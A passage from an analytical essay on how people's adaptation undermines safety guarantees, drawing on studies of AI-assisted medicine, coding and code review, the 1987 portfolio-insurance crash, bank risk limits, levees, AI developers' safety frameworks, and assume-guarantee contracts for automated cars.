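A change in the patients' age or sex doesn't seem to explain the fall. The raw rates imply an odds ratio of 0.73. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network reports a ratio of 0.69 from an analysis that included age and sex, so the adjustment made the fall slightly larger. The centres also chose at random which examinations would use the AI, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so they didn't reserve it for certain patients.

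However, nobody randomised the introduction of AI itself, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Anything else that changed during that pandemic winter, such as doctors' workload, could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

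Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark growths and searched less actively themselves, as drivers with partial automation looked away from the road. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and suspected overreliance on AI. If the cause is a habit, doctors might recover within weeks of working without AI, but if they have lost the skill, they would need retraining.

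A guarantee for colonoscopy with AI would need the probability that a doctor notices a growth the AI has missed. How well doctors detect growths without AI is only a rough guide to this. Okumura and colleagues also studied colonoscopy with AI, and an editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Doctors may therefore learn from the AI's markings in some settings and rely on them in others.

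### People who learn with AI from the start

The Polish doctors learned their profession before the AI arrived, but their successors may learn it with AI already in use. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot affects learning among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They divided the students into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot, and the third with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

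Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those with only textbooks and notes, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but their test scores only matched those of the textbook group. The harm therefore depended on the chatbot's design. A school or company that judged people's skill by their work with the AI would overestimate it in both chatbot groups.

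Professionals also learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI writes the code. In a randomised trial published by Anthropic (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and all of them knew a quiz would follow. The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference.

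The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers by their habits:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
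| Handed over more and more of the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as the engineers without AI. But they chose those habits, and they may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence that design can prevent the harm, because the researchers assigned the hint version.

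Neither trial tested whether people understand work that an agent has done for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students did not know that they would later answer questions about their code. Those with the agent produced more accurate games but understood their code less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, the average chatbot user would understand their own code better than about 79% of the agent users.

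All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did little better than the others, although they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for how well the first version worked, the agent users did worse. Novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so an employer who looked only at the finished code couldn't tell who could check the agent's next piece of work. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task into the prompt tended to score lowest, but again they had chosen to work that way, so these habits may not have caused the low scores.

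People may not notice how working with AI affects them. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 participants read unfamiliar code with and without AI help while responding to occasional touch signals. AI help slowed their reactions by 11.2%, which suggests that the task was taking up more of their attention. They stayed slower in a later test without AI. Yet they rated the task about equally difficult with and without AI help. Nearly everyone answered the questions about the code correctly, so the experiment couldn't show whether their understanding had suffered.

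### More code than reviewers can read

Even people who remain careful and skilled can check only a limited amount of work. Software teams record their checking in unusual detail. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which colleagues may comment on or approve before somebody merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, a developer can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Reviewers faced the whole increase, though AI was probably not its only cause. When the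 researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide trends, they estimated a 1.46-fold gain, and some other methods gave lower estimates.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
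| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, there were 3,100 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 110 to about 990. Yet the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. The reviewers had apparently not become lazier. They were in the same position as the people in the invented example whose output doubled, and the company used automated reviewers to make up for the missing human review.

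Despite this, the usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts also fell a little. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

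A flat revert rate is good evidence that the code did not suddenly become much worse in ways that developers noticed and chose to undo. But people can only revert faults they notice, and they were reading a smaller share of the code, so the rate could have stayed flat even if quality fell. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

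Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the usage level of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new, and AI tools may label more of their work as fixes. Even if the rate of serious faults stays constant, their number grows with the volume of pull requests. If 1% of pull requests cause a serious fault, the count rises from 10 to 31 when the volume goes from 1,000 to 3,100. This increase would break a guarantee about faults per month but not one about faults per change.

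This was one company with a public target and no limits on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard it as close to a best case for gains in output. Records from other projects also show little human review, but the evidence on whether AI is the reason is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the pattern was reversed for changes written without AI.

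*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers looked at AI-written pull requests less often than at others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people were responsible for it. Comments per line of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no detectable AI use. Reviewers may have become less thorough with everyone's code, or many of those pull requests may have contained undetected AI-written code.

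Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) also gave mixed reports. They said that with AI they reviewed fewer pull requests, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before.

### Measurements that are still missing

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, and the Polish comparison covered three months on either side of the change. A later Anthropic report puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so a regular user gets more exposure in two weeks than any participant in the programming trials. The usage records from He and colleagues cover a longer period, 28 months, and *Evolving with AI* (2026) also analyses developers' logs over time. But logs can't show whether someone who approves a change would have recognised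 a fault in it.

None of these studies follows the same people's unaided skill over several years, so it's unknown whether the losses keep growing, level off, or reverse as people learn to supervise better. None of them tested whether the Polish doctors' detection rate recovered after a period without AI. Such a test would help distinguish a habit from a lost skill. Students who learn less in one set of lessons may catch up later, when a job requires it.

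The studies also measure the parts of the formula separately. He and colleagues counted reviews but not the faults reviewers missed, while Shen and Tamkin tested skill in people who had no reason to check anything afterwards. A company could estimate c × s directly by planting known faults in a random sample of its own pull requests, recording how many its reviewers found, and removing the faults before release. Repeating this every few months with the same reviewers would show whether the assumption still held. Reviewers who knew about the planted faults would probably read more carefully, so the result would hold only while the company kept planting them.

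## Case studies of institutions that reorganised around a guarantee

Institutions respond to a guarantee with contracts, buildings and rules, which are harder to reverse than a pedestrian's habits. These responses are also harder to study than those of drivers or doctors, because researchers can't randomly assign guarantees to pension funds or river towns. Most of the evidence therefore comes from reconstructing single events.

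### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the early 1980s, the finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein began to sell American pension funds a strategy called portfolio insurance. They promised it would cap a fund's losses while letting the fund keep most of its gains if share prices rose. Bruce Jacobs, an investment manager and critic of the strategy, recalled in Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000) the promise that it would replicate the payoffs of options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price however far the market falls. Funds using portfolio insurance followed a formula for selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as they rose, without a contract that guaranteed them a price.

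Suppose a fund using a simple version of the formula is worth $100 million and must not fall below $90 million. It aims to hold shares worth five times its margin above the floor, so it starts with $50 million in shares and keeps the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $5 million and its margin halves. It should now hold $25 million in shares but has $45 million, so it sells $20 million. If prices fall in small steps and the fund sells after each one, it never reaches the floor. If they fall by more than 20% before it can sell anything, it loses more than $10 million and falls below the floor.

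The strategy therefore assumed that prices would move in small steps and that somebody would buy the shares at close to the last price. That was reasonable for a single fund in a large market. But many funds used the strategy, and by the autumn of 1987 it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash. The task force calculated that a 10% fall in the market required portfolio insurers to sell about 20% of these shares, or $12 billion at the lower estimate.

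The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend, leaving a backlog of at least $8 billion. On Monday 19 October they sold nearly $2 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, out of total sales of just under $21 billion. They also sold $4 billion of futures, contracts that track a share index. This was over 40% of the day's futures volume, excluding floor traders dealing for themselves. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 20.5% that day. If it had fallen that far in one step, the fund in the example would have ended at $89.75 million, slightly below its floor.

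In *Counterperformativity*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Bamford treat the 1987 crash as their main example of a model that becomes less accurate because people use it. Traders who hedge according to a model buy and sell the underlying shares, which can change prices in ways the model assumes won't happen. Brisset describes Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's claim that the opposite happened earlier, when the standard formula for option prices worked well in Chicago from 1973 to 1987 partly because traders used it to anticipate prices.

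The task force concluded that portfolio insurance had contributed directly and indirectly to the severity of the 1987 crash, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Congress's audit office, the GAO, was less specific, and its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988) blamed a combination of macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors. MacKenzie (2006) wrote only of a "possibility" that the strategy had made the crash worse.

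The best evidence against portfolio insurance having played a large role in the crash comes from other countries. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), the economist Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets. Prices fell by more than 20% that month in 19 of them, though few had much portfolio insurance. Measured in local currencies, the American fall was one of the smallest. Something else must have started the worldwide decline, unless the American crash frightened investors elsewhere.

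Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) used a theory of how far large sales move prices to predict the falls in five crashes. The prediction for 1987 was similar to the actual fall, so selling on that scale could have produced a crash. For 1929, the theory predicted a larger fall than occurred. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that slower selling helped to stabilise prices then, which would make the speed of selling under the insurers' formulas part of the problem in 1987.

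The insurers' guarantee could fail even if something else started the crash, because it depended on them selling on time and near the last price. The backlog shows they were already behind before Monday's trading began. The causal claim about the guarantee is therefore much better supported than the one about the whole market.

Leland later studied why the market had so much trouble absorbing the sales. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), he and Gerard Gennotte modelled traders who see prices fall but don't know why. If these traders think the sellers have bad news, they stop buying. The same sales move prices much less if everybody knows a formula requires them. So the assumption depended on both how many funds used the strategy and how much outsiders knew about them.

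### Many firms with the same risk limit

Regulators can create the same problem by giving every bank the same safety rule. Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin described this in *Endogenous Risk* (2003). They call risk endogenous when it comes from the reactions of people in the market. They compare this to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians all adjusted their steps together to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more.

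Limiting possible losses is the financial equivalent of keeping one's balance. In an invented example of one round of the feedback, several firms each hold $100 million of the same asset, funded with $10 million of their own money and $90 million of borrowed money. Past prices suggest that the asset loses 10% of its value on a bad day. The rule requires a firm's own money to cover that loss, so a firm can hold at most ten times its own money.

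The price now falls by 1%. Each firm's holding is worth $99 million, but its own money has fallen to $9 million, so it may hold only $90 million. It has to sell $9 million, or about 9% of its holding. One small firm could do this without affecting the price. But suppose the price falls by 0.5% whenever all the firms together sell a tenth of their holdings. Their sales then lower the price by another 0.45%, which forces a further round of sales. The loop gain is about 0.45, and the original fall of 1% grows to about 1.8%.

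In a thinner market, where selling a tenth of the holdings lowers the price by 1.2%, the loop gain would exceed 1, so each fall would be larger than the last. The price would keep falling until new buyers arrived or the firms stopped following the rule. A regulator who checked each firm separately would approve all of them in either market.

The Lucas critique applies to risk limits because the estimate of losses on a bad day comes from a period before everybody followed the limit. Risk limits may still do more good than harm, since a firm without one might borrow far more and fail after a smaller fall in prices. How much the limits worsen a fall depends on how similar the firms' holdings are and how many other buyers there are, so regulators have to measure both.

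### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it until the water reaches a certain level. Many American levees have to hold back a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The chance of at least one larger flood during a 30-year mortgage is 26%, but people often take the standard as a promise of safety.

The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that although floods are natural, people are largely responsible for the losses. He thought the United States relied too much on dams and levees and neglected alternatives such as flood warnings and limits on building. Protection encouraged people to build on land they would otherwise have left empty, so a flood that overtopped the defences would destroy more. Later researchers named this the levee effect.

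In this invented example, a levee reduces floods from one every ten years to one every hundred. The rarer floods are deeper, so they do more damage to each house.

| | No levee | Levee, no new building | Levee, town grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses on the floodplain | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Average time between floods | 10 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| Damage per house in a flood | $50,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
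| Damage per flood | $10 million | $30 million | $150 million |
| Average damage per year | $1 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |

If nobody builds more houses, the levee saves $0.7 million a year. With 1,000 houses, average damage is $1.2 million a year higher than the engineers expected, an offset of about 170%, well above the complete offset that Peltzman claimed for car safety rules. The levee still holds back every flood it was built for, and each household is better off, with average damage falling from $5,000 a year to $1,500. The false assumption that nobody would build matters to whoever has to pay for damage to the whole town at once, such as the national government after a disaster.

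Public rules can strengthen the effect. The American flood insurance programme requires many people with mortgages on floodplains to buy insurance, but it drops this requirement behind levees it recognises as meeting the 1% standard. Authorities also approved a project to protect New Orleans partly because they expected it to lead to new building. Raymond Burby reported in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that 79% of the project's expected benefits came from development that the levees would make possible.

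It's hard to measure how much development a levee causes, because governments tend to build levees where towns are already growing. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding et al., 2023) compares urban growth on protected floodplains across the United States with growth in the surrounding counties. After levees went up, urban land on the floodplains expanded 62% faster than before, while growth in the surrounding counties accelerated by 29%. About half of the acceleration therefore also happened where there was no new levee to explain it. The other half may still partly reflect planners' choice of places that were about to grow.

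Satellite images suggest a weaker effect in some places. In *Nighttime light data reveal how flood protection shapes human proximity to rivers* (2018), Mård and colleagues used night-time lights to estimate how close people lived to rivers. In countries with little flood protection, people tended to move further away after damaging floods. In highly protected countries, their distance from the river didn't change significantly. Protection there seems to have kept people from leaving rather than drawn them closer. This leaves more people exposed than if some had moved away, but no more than a planner who assumed a constant population would expect.

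People behind levees may also prepare less. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared communities along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where some areas are much better protected than others. Death rates in the 2017 flood were lower in the less protected areas. Residents there had more experience of floods, but data from one flood are not enough to tell whether that experience or differences in flood depth, poverty or warnings explain the lower death rates.

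### AI safety frameworks that depend on rivals

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that list the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and the safeguards each ability requires. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work faster on safeguards. If a company had publicly said that training a certain model without safeguards was unsafe, it would have a strong reason to get them ready.

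Anthropic's policy originally committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), with an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps that appendix and separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to follow alone.

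Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In effect, the old commitment assumed that a pause would make the world safer, and Anthropic no longer believes this is always true. It adds that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen.

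The appendix contains three commitments, two of which concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could greatly accelerate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
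- If all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

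OpenAI has a similar clause. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed. It also promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In a May 2026 announcement about new legal requirements, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

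Anthropic's policy also allows a second kind of comparison, which it calls marginal risk analysis. The company may argue that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that other developers' systems would be equally dangerous whatever Anthropic did. It treats their behaviour as an outside cause, in the contractual sense.

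The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead the field pushes other companies to race too. Anthropic's chief executive partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that setting a good example works better from the front, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. If so, Anthropic's releases help produce the rival systems against which it may later measure its own.

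Such a comparison could drift far from its starting point. Suppose every developer may release a model that raises total risk by up to 10% compared with what is already available. The first release raises risk from 1 to 1.1, and the next developer measures from 1.1. After ten such releases the risk has reached 2.6, although nobody has broken the rule. If every developer had measured from the original level, the rule would have allowed only the first release. Neither company has adopted a rule with a percentage like this, but any test that compares a system only with its current rivals has the same weakness.

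Anthropic's policy includes some protection against a drifting baseline. In its regular Risk Reports, the company has to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other systems. When the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision, the report must compare competitors' abilities and safeguards, and both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports assess overall as well as marginal risk, so Anthropic can signal when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is too high. These rules would make the drift visible, but they don't set a level at which the company has to stop.

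Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when a company can't give enough assurance about risk. The strength of this objection depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. If they would carry on regardless, Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing and do little to reduce the risk. If they are racing partly because Anthropic is, a pause would slow them too, and the old commitment would do more good than the new policy implies.

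Rivals can also raise each other's safety standards, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, credits OpenAI with following Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators. He adds that neither company has given them the full access it promised.

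Anthropic has not based all its decisions on what competitors do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 the company postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks to improve security and other safeguards. Amodei called this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that only matched its rivals would have had no reason to delay. However, Anthropic could probably wait six weeks without losing its place, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a year.

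The competitor commitments may soon face a test. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model didn't seem to have crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that they posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

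So far, there is much less evidence that releases lead companies to lower their safeguards than there is about the effects of levees or portfolio insurance. Anthropic changed its policy because of a situation it expected, and its critics are also predicting how companies will behave. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment, and Anthropic's duty to describe competitors' safeguards when it relies on them, would at least create a dated record. Outsiders could then check whether a company's requirements fell after a rival's release, and whether that rival had been responding to an earlier release by the same company.

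## Contracts that include people's response to the system

Levees and portfolio insurance both led people to act in ways that made the assumptions behind them false. A designer who expects such a response can allow for it in the contract. The most direct way is to prove the system safe whatever people do. A designer can also promise only how the machine behaves, calculate what behaviour the machine and the people will settle into, or keep the machine's influence on people small. Each approach has a drawback, usually a weaker guarantee or a more expensive machine.

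### Allowing for anything people might do

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues depends on a mathematical model of the world, which often has to include people. They doubt that anybody can model human behaviour both accurately and in a form that humans can check, since an accurate model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists possible behaviours for each person without ranking them by likelihood. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every combination of these behaviours, just as a proof that White can force checkmate in three moves has to cover every legal reply, however unlikely.

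If a contract's assumption allows for every way people could respond to the system, no response can make it false. This matters if, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect, powerful AI creates situations nobody has seen before. They describe an automated car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. A proof that allowed for more aggressive drivers would still hold if other drivers became more aggressive in the ways it covered.

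But the more behaviours the set contains, the less a system can guarantee. Suppose a car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian may step out five metres ahead, the car can stop in time only at 27 km/h or less. At two metres, the limit is about 15 km/h. Keeping to these speeds beside every busy pavement would make the car safe, but too slow for most people to want to ride in it.

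The robotaxi company from the earlier example promised at most 1 collision per million encounters. To keep that promise whatever pedestrians did, it would have to allow for a step-out in every encounter. Its car could then hit someone in at most 1 in a million step-outs, a rate 100 times lower than the 1 in 10,000 it achieves. The company could narrow the range of behaviour it has to allow for by using physical limits, such as how fast a person can run. A limit based on habit would bring back the original problem, because people's habits can change in response to the car.

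Dalrymple and colleagues accept that some parts of a world model will be more rigorous than others, with strong models of a system's sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings. They also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

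(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step is a day and ε is 0.1%, this gives 69% after a year. However, the same ε has to hold for the whole year. If people adapt gradually, the model is more likely to be wrong on day 300 than on day 3, so an ε estimated in the first week would be too low.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which employed Dalrymple, has since funded mathematical tools and trial applications through its Safeguarded AI programme. Better tools may let a verifier check a larger set of behaviours, but somebody still has to decide which ones to include.

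### Promising only the machine's own conduct

A company can avoid most assumptions about other people if it promises less about outcomes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, took this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules aim to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision, though it may still be in one that someone else causes.

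One rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

d = vρ + ½kρ² + (v + kρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to k. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front may brake as hard as B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and k = 2, b = 6 and B = 10 metres per second squared, the car behind must stay at least 27 metres back.

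The same four constants describe different people depending on which car is in front:

| Constant | Automated car behind a human | Human behind an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | The maker chooses it | Depends on the driver's attention |
| Acceleration before braking k | The maker chooses it | Depends on the driver's habits |
| Least braking b | The maker chooses it | Depends on the driver's habits |
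| Hardest braking in front B | Tyres and brakes limit it | The maker chooses it |

When the automated car is behind, B, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, is the only constant that depends on the other driver. If the company assumed 8 instead of 10, its car would stay only 22 metres back and could hit a driver who braked at 10. But people can't change B much in response to the system.

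When a human drives the car behind, the constants for response time, acceleration and braking depend on that driver. With the same acceleration and braking, a driver who responds in one second needs a gap of 41 metres, while one who takes two seconds needs 72. If drivers pay less attention as traffic becomes smoother, more of them will be too close to the car ahead. RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping the distance, so a rear-end collision doesn't break the company's promise.

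Other situations require more assumptions. On a narrow road, the safe distance depends on how soon and how hard an oncoming driver will brake. Beside a row of parked cars, it depends on how fast a hidden pedestrian might emerge. The automated cars' own behaviour can affect whether some of these assumptions hold. For example, drivers who have learned that automated cars always make room may brake later when they meet one head-on.

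Promising how a system will behave can't remove these assumptions entirely. Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021), in *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, point out that a system can't restrict its own inputs. Any limit on those inputs that a guarantee relies on therefore has to be among the assumptions. For a car, the inputs include what other road users do.

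Shali and colleagues say that one contract refines another if it gives stricter guarantees under weaker assumptions. RSS doesn't refine the robotaxi company's original promise because, although it assumes less about how often pedestrians step out, it also guarantees less about how many of them the car will hit. If every collision involves someone who steps out too close for any car to stop, collisions could rise from the promised 1 per million encounters to 2.9 without the car ever being at fault. A court may accept that guarantee, but a hospital that has to plan for the injured needs a limit on collisions, whoever is at fault.

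### Circular promises

To keep a promise about the number of collisions, the company has to work out how its design and pedestrians' habits affect each other. We can describe this with two contracts, each of which assumes what the other guarantees. The car yields in at most a certain share of encounters if pedestrians don't step out too often, and pedestrians step out at most a certain number of times if the car doesn't yield too often.

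Two contracts of this kind can both hold and still achieve nothing. For example, if two neighbours each promise to be quiet as long as the other is, and both play loud music, neither has broken their promise.

Two neighbours that both start quietly may not stay quiet. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021) give an example in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*. A component's output x starts at 0 and grows at the rate √w, where w is its input. If the input is always 0, so is the output, and the component satisfies the contract "zero in, zero out". If the output is connected to the input, x grows at the rate √x. The output can then stay at 0, but it can also follow x = t²/4, because that curve grows at the rate t/2, which equals √x. In that case the output leaves 0 without the component ever breaking its contract.

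A delay solves this problem. Suppose the connection delays each value by one second and outputs 0 during the first second. The input is then 0 for the first second, so x is too. This makes the input 0 for the next second, and so on forever. Saoud and colleagues prove that circular reasoning is valid, under some technical conditions, if every loop contains at least one component whose guarantee holds slightly longer than its assumption does.

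Pedestrians can react only to yielding they have seen or heard about, so their response comes after a delay. The company can therefore reason in rounds, taking the car's behaviour first and the pedestrians' response next, but it still has to find out whether these rounds lead to a step-out rate its car can handle.

### The small-gain condition

In *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2017), Kim, Arcak and Seshia introduced parametric contracts, which give a different guarantee for each level of the assumption. Al Khatib and Zamani, in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts* (2020), explain that a fixed contract gives a coarse guarantee because it has to be based on the worst environment its designer allows for, while a parametric contract can give a stronger guarantee when the environment turns out to be better.

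Kim and colleagues generalised a theorem from control engineering about connected components. If a disturbance passes through two components and comes back smaller than it started (a loop gain below 1), the components don't amplify each other without limit. The generalised theorem also covers properties other than the size of a disturbance, such as whether something keeps recurring. Kim and colleagues used it to certify that congestion on two connected stretches of freeway would be intermittent.

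In *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018), Chen, Anderson and colleagues separate assumptions about outside causes from assumptions about feedback. For a robotaxi, snow would be an outside cause and step-outs would be feedback. Their method starts with a feedback assumption that is already true and derives a guarantee from it. That guarantee supports a new, possibly tighter assumption, and the process repeats. Al Khatib and Zamani show that if the sequence converges, the whole system satisfies the guarantee at the limit.

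### The robotaxi example, solved

Suppose that a car built for a step-outs per 1,000 encounters has to yield in a share

y = 0.5 + 0.01a

of encounters, up to a maximum of 1. For a = 10, this gives the original 60%. Pedestrians still follow r = 5 + 40y, so the number of step-outs in use is

r = 5 + 40(0.5 + 0.01a) = 25 + 0.4a.

The loop gain is 0.4, because raising the assumption by 10 leads to 4 more step-outs. The assumption is true in use if r is no higher than a, which requires

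a ≥ 25/0.6 ≈ 41.7.

The company can reach this figure from below, by correcting its street count, or from above, by starting with a step-out in every encounter.

| Starting point | Assumed step-outs per 1,000 | Share in which the car yields | Step-outs per 1,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street count | 10 | 60% | 29 |
| | 29 | 79% | 36.6 |
| | 36.6 | 86.6% | 39.6 |
| Every encounter | 1,000 | 100% | 45 |
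| | 45 | 95% | 43 |
| | 43 | 93% | 42.2 |

Both sequences approach 41.7, but only the assumptions in the descending sequence are true. If the company ran out of time and deployed its third design, the guarantee would be valid only if the company had started from above 41.7. This is why Chen and colleagues require the first assumption to be true. In this example, the company can always start by assuming that cars yield in at most 100% of encounters, which is necessarily true. According to Saoud and colleagues, the theorem by Kim and colleagues also needs at least one component whose contract holds whatever the other components do.

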